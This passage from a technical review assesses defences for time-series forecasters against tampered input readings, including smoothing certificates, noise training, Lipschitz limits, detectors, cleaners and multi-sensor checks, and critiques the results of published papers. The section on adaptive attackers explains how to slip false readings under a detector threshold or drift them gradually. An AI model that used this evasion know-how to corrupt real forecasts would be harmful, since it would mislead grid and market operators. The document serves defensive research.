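Smoothing loses more accuracy on clean inputs where the forecaster's response bends. Suppose the forecast is $\max(0,x)$, as it might be for a quantity that can't go below zero. At $x = 0$, the correct forecast is 0, but half of the noisy copies give positive values, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the mean over all copies is $0.5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.20. The averaging that causes this bias also protects the forecast. It makes the slope at $x = 0$ equal to 0.5, compared with 1 just above zero in the original forecaster, so an attack that raises the input from 0 to 0.25 moves the forecast by 0.15 instead of 0.25. The bias falls to 0.04 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.004 at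 $x = 1$, so the loss of accuracy on clean inputs depends on how often real windows fall near such bends.

Using the median avoids the bias in this example, since the median of $\max(0,x+z)$ is $\max(0,x)$, but it leaves the attacker's influence unchanged.

Smoothing works best when it removes fine ripples in the forecaster's output that carry no information. The forecaster $0.9x+0.05\sin(20x)$ has a slope of up to 1.9, and averaging over noise with $\sigma$ = 0.5 removes the ripple almost completely, leaving a slope of 0.9. If the ripple was an artefact of training, error on clean inputs also falls slightly.

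### Smoothing a probabilistic forecaster

Yoon and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to certify probabilistic forecasters in this way. Their method draws one sample of the future from each noisy copy, and these samples form the smoothed forecast distribution. Smoothing widens the distribution even when its centre doesn't move. If the one-weight forecaster's spread is correct, with a standard deviation of 0.44, smoothing with $\sigma$ = 0.5 increases the standard deviation to 0.63. The "80%" interval then contains 93% of outcomes, and CRPS rises by about 4%.

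Their certificate limits the average gap between the quantiles of the clean and attacked forecasts. For very small attacks, the gap per unit of attack is at most

$$\frac1\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(G(r))\big)\,dr,$$

where $G$ is the cumulative distribution function of the smoothed forecast and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. For a normal forecast with standard deviation $s$, this works out at $s/\sigma$. In the one-weight example it is 1.25, against a true sensitivity of 0.9. With $\sigma$ = 0.1 it is 4.5, because $s$ includes the forecaster's ordinary uncertainty about the future, which has nothing to do with the attack.

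For larger attacks, Yoon and colleagues prove that the gap is at most some constant times the attack size, but they report no numerical values. The constant in their proof can be large. It is about 200 for a window of 96 readings, $\sigma$ = 0.5, and forecasts with means between −3 and 3 and a variance of 0.19. The certified shift under an attack of size 0.25 is then 50, although the mean forecast cannot move by more than 6. They note that a tighter constant is possible.

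The tests used DeepAR, a recurrent network that predicts one step at a time, with ten training runs per dataset. Error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute true values. The sizes of the attack and the smoothing noise are measured relative to each reading. An attack of size 0.6 on a 96-hour window can change every reading by about 6% or a single one by 60%. The smoothing noise has a standard deviation of 50% of each reading, except on electricity, where it is 10%. The "noise-trained" models learned from data with 10% noise added. Each table cell gives the error on clean inputs, then the error under an attack of size 0.6.

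| Dataset and step forecast | Undefended | Smoothed | Noise-trained | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates, first | 0.008 / 0.178 | 0.015 / 0.154 | 0.013 / 0.064 | 0.014 / 0.063 |
| Exchange rates, last | 0.036 / 0.164 | 0.043 / 0.142 | 0.022 / 0.035 | 0.023 / 0.031 |
| M4-Daily, first | 0.018 / 0.254 | 0.026 / 0.226 | 0.027 / 0.119 | 0.028 / 0.124 |
| M4-Daily, last | 0.062 / 0.247 | 0.065 / 0.209 | 0.056 / 0.084 | 0.055 / 0.085 |
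| Traffic, first | 0.146 / 0.467 | 0.196 / 0.412 | 0.149 / 0.359 | 0.186 / 0.356 |
| Traffic, last | 0.183 / 0.309 | 0.229 / 0.296 | 0.179 / 0.279 | 0.213 / 0.272 |
| Electricity, first | 0.071 / 0.472 | 0.066 / 0.474 | 0.069 / 0.239 | 0.065 / 0.241 |
| Electricity, last | 0.093 / 0.259 | 0.093 / 0.260 | 0.086 / 0.208 | 0.086 / 0.208 |

Smoothing alone loses too much accuracy on clean inputs for the protection it gives here. On the traffic data, it raised the clean error of the first-hour forecast by 34% and cut the attacked error by 12%, so it lowers average error only if attackers tamper with more than about 48% of forecasts. Under a weaker attack of size 0.2, the smoothed forecaster had a higher error than the undefended one (0.240 against 0.220). On the electricity data, with less noise, smoothing gave no protection.

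Training with noise did much better. On the same traffic forecasts, it raised clean error by 2% and cut attacked error by 23%, giving a break-even share of about 3%. Smoothing the noise-trained model as well raised clean error by another 25% and cut attacked error by less than 1%. The operator would accept that extra clean error almost entirely to get a certificate, and nobody has calculated how wide the certificate is.

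For the attacked forecasts, Yoon and colleagues report the largest errors they found across several false targets, so these figures don't show how close an attacker could bring the forecasts to one chosen value.

Yoon and colleagues also address a problem specific to forecasting, which is how to stop one false new reading from shifting the forecasts for the remaining steps. Their method adds noise only to the new readings and to the model's own earlier predictions, which the model uses as inputs for later steps, and then averages the resulting forecasts. They tested it by appending one false reading and measuring how much the later forecasts changed. On exchange rates, with a reading twice its true value, the relative change fell from 0.150 to 0.101. Noise training alone reduced it more, to 0.036. When the new reading was genuine, however, the method raised the change from 0.003 to 0.024.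 A forecaster that ignored new readings altogether would also do well on this measure.

### Recovering accuracy by training with noise

A forecaster trained without noisy windows may forecast badly from them, and averaging bad forecasts doesn't necessarily give a good one. Noise-augmented training addresses this by adding fresh noise to the training windows. It takes much less computation than adversarial training because it doesn't search for an attack.

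The evidence conflicts on whether noise-augmented training reduces accuracy on clean inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which concerns classifiers, lists lower clean accuracy among its drawbacks. But Yoon and colleagues found that clean error over the whole forecast horizon fell from 0.024 to 0.018 on exchange rates, from 0.131 to 0.127 on traffic and from 0.075 to 0.067 on electricity, though each fall is only about two standard errors.

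Noise training made forecasts less accurate at the first step of the horizon, which those averages don't show. The first-step error rose from 0.008 to 0.013 on exchange rates and from 0.018 to 0.027 on M4-Daily, a collection of daily series that the whole-horizon comparison leaves out. Exchange rates usually move by much less than 10% in a day, so yesterday's value is a very good forecast for today. Adding 10% noise in training probably trains the model not to rely on that value.

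Training the one-weight forecaster with more input noise increases its error on clean inputs. The noise adds a penalty of $\sigma^2w^2$ to the training loss, so the best weight becomes $0.9/(1+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma$ = 0.1, the weight is 0.89 and clean error rises by 0.04%. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, the weight is 0.72 and clean error rises by 17%. All of this increase comes from training on noisy inputs, because smoothing the original forecaster without retraining would leave its clean error unchanged. Developers could instead train the average of the noisy forecasts to match the true future. This would leave the weight at 0.9, but each training step would need many runs of the forecaster.

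Another option is to remove most of the added noise before passing the window to the forecaster. Chiang and colleagues put a denoising network in front of their object detector, and *Stochastic BIQA* (2024), which applies median smoothing to image quality scores, describes this step as improving the detector's accuracy. The main model does not need retraining. But a denoiser for time series would have to distinguish noise from a real jump in demand, and its errors would further reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

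### Tighter certificates, and the largest forecasters

The guarantee for the mean is weak because it allows for any forecaster with the same range. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, tighten it by using more of what the noisy forecasts reveal. Let $C$ be their variance and $G$ the gradient of the smoothed forecast. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ can then move the smoothed forecast by at most

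$$\varepsilon\lVert G\rVert_2+\sqrt{C-\sigma^2\lVert G\rVert_2^2}\,\sqrt{e^{\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2}-1-\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The first term is the shift that the attack would cause in a linear forecaster with this gradient. The second allows for curvature and is zero for a linear forecaster. At the bend in $\max(0,x)$, with $\sigma$ = 0.5 and an attack of 0.25, the formula gives 0.153, compared with a true shift of 0.149. The limit based on a range of 6 gives about 1.2.

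The formula needs estimates of $C$ and $G$, and Zhang and Frank's confidence intervals for them are only approximate. In a test on 100 images of rotated digits, PGD broke two of the certificates, one of them with an attack 39% as large as the certified size. On the images where Zhang and Frank could measure the gap, successful attacks averaged 3.4 times the certified size.

Zhang and Frank also certified a pretrained network that estimates age from a photograph, without retraining it. This suggests that noise-augmented training isn't always necessary. But the best-certified version used noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which hides most of the picture. A network that gave nearly the same age for every face would also have a large certificate, so the size of a certificate is hard to interpret without knowing the network's error on clean photographs.

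Certified forecasting has developed more slowly. Liu and colleagues extended smoothing to models that forecast many series, but *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) deals with classifiers. *GeoCert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims certified forecasts for energy, weather, finance and traffic, with lower errors and 97.5% less computation. Its certificate mainly concerns whether a forecast satisfies constraints such as physical laws, but a false forecast of high demand can satisfy them all. The paper also claims certified validity on all test sequences but reports certification rates of about 0.92, so its claims need independent confirmation.

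As of October 2026, no certificate appears to have been published for a time-series foundation model. One is mathematically possible, since smoothing needs only the model's outputs, but each certified forecast would require running the model hundreds or thousands of times. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names this computing time as the method's main weakness.

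A certificate would settle whether a model is robust when attacks leave the question open. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the foundation model UniTS on US births, PGD raised its CRPS by only 6% and a black-box search didn't raise it at all. UniTS may be robust on that dataset, or both attacks may have failed to find a more damaging perturbation.

### Limiting the network's sensitivity

The alternative to smoothing is to build the limit into the forecaster. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most $L$ times that amount. A forecaster with a known $L$ has a certificate for every window at once, without added noise or repeated runs. For a linear state-space model, Anand and Pappas derive a certificate of this kind, the largest singular value of the model's input-to-forecast matrix.

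*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) notes that computing the smallest valid $L$ for a general network is NP-hard. Developers therefore often multiply the limits of the separate layers, but the product can be far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies two internal values by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a limit of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave both values unchanged and their true limit is 1. Networks designed with a limit in mind avoid much of this overestimation. The same paper states that most deep networks are Lipschitz continuous but makes an exception for attention-based ones, which is a serious obstacle because many large forecasters use attention.

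Training under a Lipschitz limit means minimising the usual error subject to $\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le L$. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) explains that the set of permitted parameters is non-convex, and searches a simpler region inside it. Every network in that region satisfies the limit, but the search may miss a more accurate one outside it.

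Tan and Wu (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks*, prove that their networks can approximate any function with a limit of 1. Accuracy therefore needn't suffer if the best forecaster is within the limit. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) gives a simple demonstration, using data with one large outlier to fit a curve whose slope never exceeds 1. The outlier did not affect the fit of networks with a limit of 1, but unrestricted networks bent towards it.

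If the best forecaster is more sensitive to its inputs than the limit allows, imposing the limit must raise clean error. The two-lag forecaster, with weights of 1.6 and −0.7, has a Euclidean sensitivity of 1.75. Limiting sensitivity to 1.6 raises its clean squared error by about 2.5%. Limiting it to 1 changes the weights to about 0.99 and −0.12 and raises the error by 72%.

### When a true bound is too wide to help

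An operator needs a certificate to rule out the false forecasts that would cause harm. Suppose a utility would buy too much power if its forecast were 0.2 too high, and an attacker can change each of 84 hourly readings by up to 0.1. If the forecaster uses only the latest reading, with a weight of 0.9, the attacker can move the forecast by at most 0.09, which is not enough to make the utility overbuy.

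The smoothing certificate can't show this. Changing all 84 readings by 0.1 is an attack of Euclidean size $0.1\sqrt{84}$, or 0.92. The certificate has to cover every attack of that size, including one that changes only the latest reading, so it allows the forecast to shift by 0.82. This bound is correct but nine times the true maximum. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, the bound runs from the 3rd to the 97th percentile of the noisy forecasts. For a window of 512 readings, the percentiles are so extreme that estimating them would take about a million noisy forecasts.

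The certified bound is tighter when it covers only the inputs an attacker can change. If only the latest three readings come from a feed that outsiders can reach, the operator can add noise to only those three. The attack then has a Euclidean size of at most 0.17, and the certified shift falls to 0.16, which rules out the harmful forecast. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes a more general version that uses different amounts of noise in different directions.

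Certifying the quantity that the decision depends on also helps. A utility that buys power by the day can smooth the day's total directly. Adding up 24 hourly limits could give a looser bound than necessary, because it allows for a single attack that pushes every hour to its worst value at once, which may be impossible.

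## Detecting and cleaning tampered inputs without retraining the forecaster

A detector in front of a forecaster flags suspicious input windows. The original forecaster handles the rest, so those forecasts are the same as they would be without a defence. When the detector flags a window, the operator can repair the readings or switch to a fallback forecaster, which is more robust but usually less accurate. Error on clean windows can therefore rise only when a false alarm leads to an unnecessary repair or switch. The design also suits operators who rent a forecaster over the internet and cannot retrain it.

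### What false alarms cost

Let $a$ be the false alarm rate, $f_0$ the original forecaster and $f_b$ whatever replaces it after an alarm. The clean error is then

$$(1-a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_0)\mid\text{passed}\big]+a\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_b)\mid\text{flagged}\big],$$

and subtracting the error of the undefended forecaster leaves the clean cost:

$$C=a\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_b)\mid\text{flagged}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_0)\mid\text{flagged}\big]\Big).$$

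Suppose the original forecaster has an error of 1.00, the fallback has an error of 1.20, and the detector flags a random 5% of clean windows. The average error on clean windows is then 0.95 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 1.20 = 1.01, a rise of 1%.

But false alarms tend to fall on heatwaves, storms and public holidays, because detectors flag unusual windows. Suppose the 5% all fall on such events, where the original forecaster has an error of 2.0 and the fallback 3.2. The clean error then rises by 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06, six times as much, and the whole increase comes when accurate forecasts probably matter most.

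If attacks raise the undefended error to 3.0, the fallback's error on attacked windows is 1.5, and the detector catches 80% of attacks, then the average error on attacked windows falls to 1.8. By the break-even formula, the defence lowers overall average error if attackers tamper with more than 0.8% of forecasts, assuming false alarms are random. If false alarms fall on real events, the threshold rises to 4.8%. Retraining broke even at 2% in the earlier example, where it raised clean error by 3% and halved the error on attacked windows, so a detector can do better or worse than retraining depending on which clean windows it flags.

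Overlapping windows increase the number of false alarms. With an 84-hour window, one odd event can set off 84 hourly alarms, so five such events a year can produce a false alarm rate of about 5%.

When attacks are rare, almost all alarms will also be false. If an attacker tampers with one window in 10,000, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate, only about one alarm in 560 is real. An hourly forecaster would raise about 36 false alarms a month, too many for most operators to investigate, so the response has to be automatic and do little harm when the alarm is false.

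### Detectors

Reconstruction detectors, such as the autoencoder of Anand and Pappas, flag input patterns that were rare in the training data, so the first heatwave of a new kind will look like tampering. Babayomi and Kim (2025) combine reconstruction error with forecast uncertainty for solar power forecasts in *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Cyber-Resilient Microgrid Energy Management*. This might reduce false alarms if forecast uncertainty is also high on unusual but genuine days, though it could also cause the detector to miss attacks on those days.

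Residual detectors compare each new reading with the earlier forecast of it. In the series where each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, the differences (residuals) have a standard deviation of 0.44, and a threshold of 0.85 flags 5% of clean readings. Raising one reading by 0.5 shifts the next forecast by 0.45, but the detector flags it only about 21% of the time. It flags a reading raised by 0.09 barely more often than a clean one. A residual detector also flags every real jump that the forecaster failed to predict. *A resilient cyber physical demand forecasting system for critical infrastructures* (2022) reports that treating any drastic change in demand as an attack often produces extremely high false positive rates, because demand patterns keep changing naturally.

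A third kind of detector checks for disagreement between forecasts that should match. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed one for pretrained forecasters that accept windows of any length. It splits a window into its odd-numbered and even-numbered readings (or draws random subsets), makes a forecast from each part, and flags the window if the correlation between the forecasts is low. The attacker tuned the false readings to work together in the full window, so their effect on the parts should be less consistent. The operator needs only clean data to set the threshold, and chooses it to give a tolerable false alarm rate, such as 1%. Ma and colleagues report strong detection for TimeGPT, TimesFM and TimeLLM on three energy datasets.

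Correlation ignores the level of a forecast, so this test can miss an attack that raises every reading by the same amount. The forecasts from both halves may rise together and remain perfectly correlated. Measuring the distance between the two forecasts wouldn't catch this attack either, and Ma and colleagues found that the choice of similarity measure mattered little. False alarms would probably come from brief real events, since a one-hour spike appears in only one of the two halves.

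Comparing forecasts from different models has a similar limit. Every accurate forecaster of the one-weight series has a weight near 0.9, so a false rise of 0.5 in the latest reading moves all of their forecasts by about 0.45, and the forecasts still agree. The comparison can therefore reveal attacks that exploit the quirks of one model, but not attacks that exploit a real relationship between past and future values.

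Developers can also train a detector on examples of attacks. Shi and colleagues use six small networks that each take one kind of evidence as input, and a seventh that combines their outputs. To check residuals without waiting for future readings, they forecast the later part of a window from the earlier part and compare the forecast with the recorded readings. Training rewards the accuracy gained by stopping an attack and penalises missed attacks, false alarms and computing time.

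The best version of the detector has an F1 score above 0.91 for every combination of dataset and attack. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught, so it depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half of the test windows were attacked and both shares were 0.91, the detector would flag 9% of clean windows. At that rate, if only one window in 10,000 were attacked, about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

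Trained detectors can also do little better than chance. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025) trained a convolutional network to recognise stock-price series altered by two slope-based attacks, and the network was 52% accurate on one attack and 56% on the other. The reported specificity was 28% and 26%, so if clean series count as negatives, as is usual, the network wrongly flagged more than 70% of them.

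### Cleaners

Clipping replaces any reading outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. It misses small attacks that stay within the range, and it cuts the top off a genuine record peak in demand. Work on an *intrusion detection tool for residential consumers* pairs a clipping filter with a decision-tree detector that classifies intrusions with 96.6% accuracy. It checks the restored load data with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares how often values occur but not their order, so the correct readings in shuffled order would pass despite being useless for forecasting.

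A median filter replaces each reading with the median of its neighbours. The latest reading has no later neighbour, so the filter uses the last three readings. When a series is rising steadily, their median is the middle reading, which is an hour out of date. Putting this filter in front of the one-weight forecaster raises its squared error on clean inputs by about 56%. But an attacker who controls only the latest reading can then move the forecast by at most 0.32 on average, however false that reading is. If an attacker raises all three readings by the same amount, the filter removes none of the change.

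Rounding readings to coarser steps, known as feature squeezing, can erase an attack or strengthen it. Suppose a filter rounds the two-lag forecaster's inputs to the nearest 0.1. If an attacker has changed each reading by 0.04, rounding restores the true values of 1.0 and 0.9. But the false readings in the earlier attack, 1.087 and 0.813, become 1.1 and 0.8, and the forecast rises from 1.17 to 1.20, further from the clean forecast of 0.97. Rounding can also erase real changes smaller than the step.

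In a master's project, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Common Adversaries*, Arora (2025) tested clipping, median filtering, Gaussian smoothing and feature squeezing on recurrent forecasters of weather, air pollution and household energy use. Arora reports that these filters effectively restored performance after FGSM and BIM attacks. The changes these attacks make often alternate up and down from one reading to the next, the pattern smoothing removes best. The result may therefore not extend to an attacker who keeps the changes smooth.

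Learned denoisers can do better because they are fitted to the patterns in real data, but they also make unusual windows look more like familiar ones. In the one-weight series, the best linear denoiser for a single reading with added noise of standard deviation 0.5 multiplies the reading by 0.8. Applying it to every window has the same effect as retraining the forecaster with that noise. It lowers the effective weight from 0.9 to 0.72 and raises clean error by 17%. To preserve clean accuracy, the operator needs either a detector that selects which windows to clean or a denoiser that has learned to leave clean windows alone.

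Shi and colleagues clean only the windows their detector rejects. Their method finds a similar clean window from the same customer's past and uses it to set the strength of a wavelet filter. The filter splits a signal into slow and fast parts and shrinks the small, fast ones. This reduced the difference between attacked and clean inputs by up to 83%, although making inputs closer on average does not guarantee a better forecast. Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at most, within the 16 that the grid standard they follow allows.

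The filter could erase small, fast changes that are real, and an unprecedented heatwave has no similar past window to copy from. After rejecting a window, the system adds only the repaired readings or a fallback to its record of trusted data. If it wrongly removes a lasting change in demand, it will compare the next readings with a record that lacks the change, and may reject them too.

Another way to purify an input window is to use a diffusion model, which is trained to remove random noise in many small steps. The defence first adds enough noise to the window to drown out the attack, and the model then removes noise until the window resembles clean data. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced this defence, called DiffPure, for images. It needs neither attacked examples nor changes to the main model.

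The difficulty is choosing how much noise to add. *TARO* (2026), which purifies time series before classification, describes a trade-off in which too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much distorts the features the classifier uses. This distortion probably harms a forecaster sooner than a classifier. A network that sorts grid events into types can tolerate a window whose level has moved by 5%, but a forecaster will usually carry most of that error into its forecast. Purification might work well against false changes that never occur in clean data, because the denoising steps would remove them, but it has no basis for removing a plausible false surge.

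As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of diffusion purification on a forecaster. The nearest work is *Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models* (2023), which cleans grid sensor readings but feeds them to a classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* lists slowness as a major limitation. That would rule out the method where only 16 milliseconds are available, but it matters much less to a utility that forecasts once an hour.

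### A classifier and a denoiser on telecom traffic

Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Boundaries*, built the fullest hybrid of detector, cleaner and standard forecaster. They forecast hourly call volumes at 100 mobile base stations in Milan, training on seven weeks and testing on the eighth. Each forecast uses just three readings, from 1, 2 and 24 hours earlier. They compared four systems:

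- a standard recurrent forecaster, trained on clean windows;
- a forecaster with the same architecture, trained only on attacked windows;
- a classifier that sends suspicious windows through a denoiser before the standard forecaster reads them;
- a classifier that sends suspicious windows to the adversarially trained forecaster, used as a fallback.

The attack is ten-step PGD with a budget between 0.1 and 0.4 of the full range of traffic volume. The attacker may alter one, two or all three readings. The table gives MSE for a classifier trained on attacks with a budget of 0.2 and other components trained on attacks with a budget of 0.3. In every row except the first, the attacker alters every test window.

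| Budget and readings altered | Standard | Adversarially trained | Classifier and denoiser | Classifier and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0173 | 0.0509 | 0.0188 | 0.0234 |
| 0.1, one | 0.0224 | 0.0517 | 0.0238 | 0.0346 |
| 0.1, three | 0.0360 | 0.0532 | 0.0327 | 0.0360 |
| 0.3, one | 0.0372 | 0.0532 | 0.0395 | 0.0505 |
| 0.3, two | 0.0690 | 0.0555 | 0.0495 | 0.0643 |
| 0.3, three | 0.1145 | 0.0579 | 0.0760 | 0.0889 |
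| 0.4, three | 0.1737 | 0.0605 | 0.1014 | 0.1112 |

The denoising hybrid raised clean error by 8.7%, compared with 194% for adversarial training. When the attacker altered two readings by up to 0.3, the hybrid had the lowest error of the four. Its lower error under attack offsets its higher clean error if attackers tamper with about 7% of forecasts in this way, or 4% if they alter all three readings. For adversarial training, that share is 37% even when attackers alter all three readings.

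When an attacker altered only one reading, the hybrid was worse than no defence at every budget in the table. The paper's abstract claims up to 2.51 times lower error on attacked data, but that figure compares the hybrid with the adversarially trained model under light attacks, where the undefended forecaster often had lower error than both. The abstract also mentions two adversarial training methods, but the experiments include only one. The other comparison uses published figures for an earlier defence, which raised a different forecaster's error by 38%, from 0.0653 to 0.0902.

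The classifier wrongly flagged 39% of clean windows, but the hybrid still lost little accuracy because each false alarm added about 0.004 to the squared error. If the false alarm rate were 5% and each one did the same harm, clean error would rise by only about 1%. Each false alarm in the fallback system added more, about 0.016. That is under half the average gap between its two forecasters' errors, so on this dataset, at least, its false alarms fell mostly on windows where switching did comparatively little harm.

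It is hard to say what false alarm rate an operator would see in practice. In tests where attacks altered one reading by up to 0.3, the classifier was right 61% of the time when no window was attacked, 68% when all were, and 83% when half were. If it classified each window separately, its accuracy on the half-attacked set would lie between 61% and 68%. Its batch normalisation, which rescales values using the other windows processed at the same time, probably made the result for each window depend on those other windows.

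The undefended forecaster is also a weak baseline. Ilbert and colleagues trained it for ten passes through the data with one parameter update per pass, so it received only ten updates. The adversarially trained model received 15. More training might have lowered both models' errors. With the reported standard deviation of 0.26, always predicting the average would give an MSE of roughly 0.07, so the adversarially trained forecaster, at 0.0509, had learned only a little from its inputs. This probably explains why attacks affected it so little. Under the two heaviest attacks in the table, the denoising hybrid did worse than always predicting the average.

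Ilbert and colleagues computed every attack on the standard forecaster alone, assuming the attacker knew its parameters and training data. They present this as a worst case in which the attacker knows as much as the defender, but the attacks were not designed to fool the classifier or survive the denoiser, and the adversarially trained model faced attacks designed for another network. The errors reported under attack are therefore probably too low for all three defences.

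### Combined defences and rotating copies

*RobustFTS*, a 2026 defence for financial forecasting models, adds random noise to the inputs in proportion to the market's recent volatility. It also trains on attacks that stay within realistic price movements, and flags input windows for which models with different architectures produce conflicting forecasts. Scaling the noise is sensible because a fixed amount would obscure the signal in a calm market and have little effect in a turbulent one.

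*RobustFTS* reports a robust prediction rate of 73.2%, against 12.4% without the defence, for a 2% rise in clean RMSE, or about 4% in squared error. That rise combines the error added by the detector with the error added by noise and adversarial training, which both affect every forecast. The detector catches 89.4% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, so if attacks were very rare, it would have the same false alarm problem as the detector in the opening example. The paper also found foundation models 18 to 21 percentage points more vulnerable than forecasters built for the task, which matters because operators usually can't retrain them.

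Another defense is to keep changing the model. *Morphence* (2021) argued, for image classifiers, that a fixed model lets attackers query it repeatedly and reuse any attack that works. *MorphStrata* (Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this defense to a transformer forecaster. It makes copies of a trained model, adds random noise to the parameters of one component in each copy, such as its attention layers, and fine-tunes each copy on attacked windows. For each forecast, the system draws several copies at random and averages their predictions. The original model stays unchanged, but fine-tuning the copies is a form of retraining, and building the set of copies took 6 to 91 times as long as training the original.

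The table compares RMSE for the undefended model, copies with noise in all their parameters, and MorphStrata. All series are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Data and attack | Budget | Undefended | Noise everywhere | MorphStrata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jena weather, FGSM | 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.072 | 0.303 |
| Jena weather, BIM | 0.1 | 0.128 | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| Jena weather, BIM | 0.5 | 0.434 | 0.143 | 0.141 |
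| Electricity load, PGD | 0.5 | 0.396 | 0.217 | 0.220 |
| Household appliances, FGSM | 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.081 |
| Household appliances, BIM | 0.5 | 3.865 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues highlight the 98% reduction in error in the last row. However, the undefended model's error there was 3.9 on a series that runs from 0 to 1, so it was predicting impossible values, and capping its forecasts at 0 and 1 would have removed most of that error. Adding noise to one component instead of all of them made almost no difference in that row. On the weather data under FGSM, adding noise to one component produced nearly twice the error of using no defence.

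No clean-input error is reported for MorphStrata, so its effect on clean accuracy is unknown. Its error on Jena under BIM was 0.141 at attack budgets of both 0.1 and 0.5. A forecaster that had learned to ignore its inputs would produce the same pattern, and measuring clean error would show whether that happened. The comparison also has no baseline of one adversarially trained model, so the benefit could come entirely from the fine-tuning rather than from rotating the copies. In the one-weight series, copies with weights of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 all respond to a false rise in the same direction, so drawing them at random gives almost no protection.

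### Attackers who know the defence

The main objection to detectors and cleaners is that they often fail once an attacker takes them into account. Work on image purification supports this objection. DiffPure did well in its original tests, which included attacks designed for it. A year later, *DiffAttack* (2023) reported successful attacks on diffusion-based purification after overcoming the randomness and unstable gradients that had made earlier attempts fail. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) warns that the robustness of such defences is hard to evaluate because they are complex.

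The clearest evidence in forecasting comes from Anand and Pappas, whose attacker raised the fine-tuned model's MAE on electricity use from 46 to 225 without setting off any extra alarms.

The residual detector for the one-weight series, with a threshold of 0.85, catches only 21% of fixed rises of 0.5. An attacker who knows the threshold can avoid detection entirely by setting each false reading so that its residual is just under 0.85. This raises the reading by 0.85 on average and the next forecast by 0.77. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 0.1% requires raising the threshold to 1.43, which lets the attacker make larger changes undetected. The choice of threshold therefore involves the same trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

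An attacker who raises the readings gradually can push them much further, because the detector compares each reading with a forecast that the previous false reading has already raised. After ten steps, the readings can be 5.6 standard deviations too high on average without triggering an alarm. A cap on the range would stop this drift, and a detector that adds up residuals over time would detect that they were always positive. Each extra check limits how far an attacker can shift the readings, but also flags some real events.

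Few of the defences tested on forecasters have faced an attacker who adapts to them. Ma and colleagues tested adaptive attacks and credit random subsampling with defeating them. Subsampling would probably stop an attacker who tunes false readings to one split. An attacker who looks for changes that work on average across many splits is harder to stop, and one who raises every reading equally doesn't need to tune anything. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how their defence works but not its exact settings. However, they evaluate it against two attack methods that predate it: DGA, which searches for changes that mislead the forecaster, and GenIAS, which generates realistic anomalies. *RobustFTS* leaves adaptive attacks to future work, as do Bhardwaj and colleagues.

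Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report that a standard detector was worse at recognising INTARG, their live attack on selected time steps, than an attack on every step. This suggests that attackers can evade detection without much effort.

An attacker can also set off the detector on purpose to force a switch to the fallback. If the fallback has an error of 3.2 during a heatwave and the original forecaster has 2.0, even crude tampering that gets detected raises the error by 1.2. The operator can limit this damage by choosing a fallback that uses no data the attacker can change, such as an average for the hour and season taken from old, verified records. Its forecasts would be mediocre, but tampering with current readings would not affect them.

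## Independent checks and trusted data: the case of weather forecasting

An operator can also protect a forecast without recognising tampered data. Using several sources limits the damage an attacker can do by controlling one of them. The operator can also compare the forecast with evidence the attacker doesn't control, such as a second forecast made from other data. Neither method changes the forecasting model. Weather forecasting is a good test case because agencies already combine data from about a hundred satellites and thousands of other instruments.

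### Three sensors

Three thermometers measure the same air, and all read 1.0. The one-weight forecaster, which multiplies the latest value by 0.9, predicts 0.9. If an attacker raises one reading to 1.6, a forecaster that uses only that thermometer predicts 1.44, which is 0.54 too high. The average of the three readings is 1.2, so a forecast based on it is 0.18 too high, a third of that error. The median is still 1.0, so a forecast based on it doesn't change. On clean data, the average and the median are both 1.0, so neither adds any error.

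Real sensors disagree slightly, so each thermometer in the table has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.2, in a series with a variance of 1. In the last column, the attacker controls one thermometer and can see the other two.

| Input to the forecaster | Clean squared error | Shift in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.222 | 0.9 times the false change |
| Average of three | 0.201 | 0.3 times the false change |
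| Median of three | 0.205 | at most 0.10 on average |
| Average, but median if readings span more than 0.82 | 0.201 | at most 0.21 on average |

The median no longer removes the attack completely, because an extremely high reading makes the higher of the two honest readings the median. On clean readings, its error is now 1.9% higher than with the average, which a well-tuned undefended forecaster would use, though 8% lower than with one sensor. The rule in the last row switches to the median on only 1% of clean readings and adds less than 0.1% to clean error, but it roughly doubles the shift an attacker can cause.

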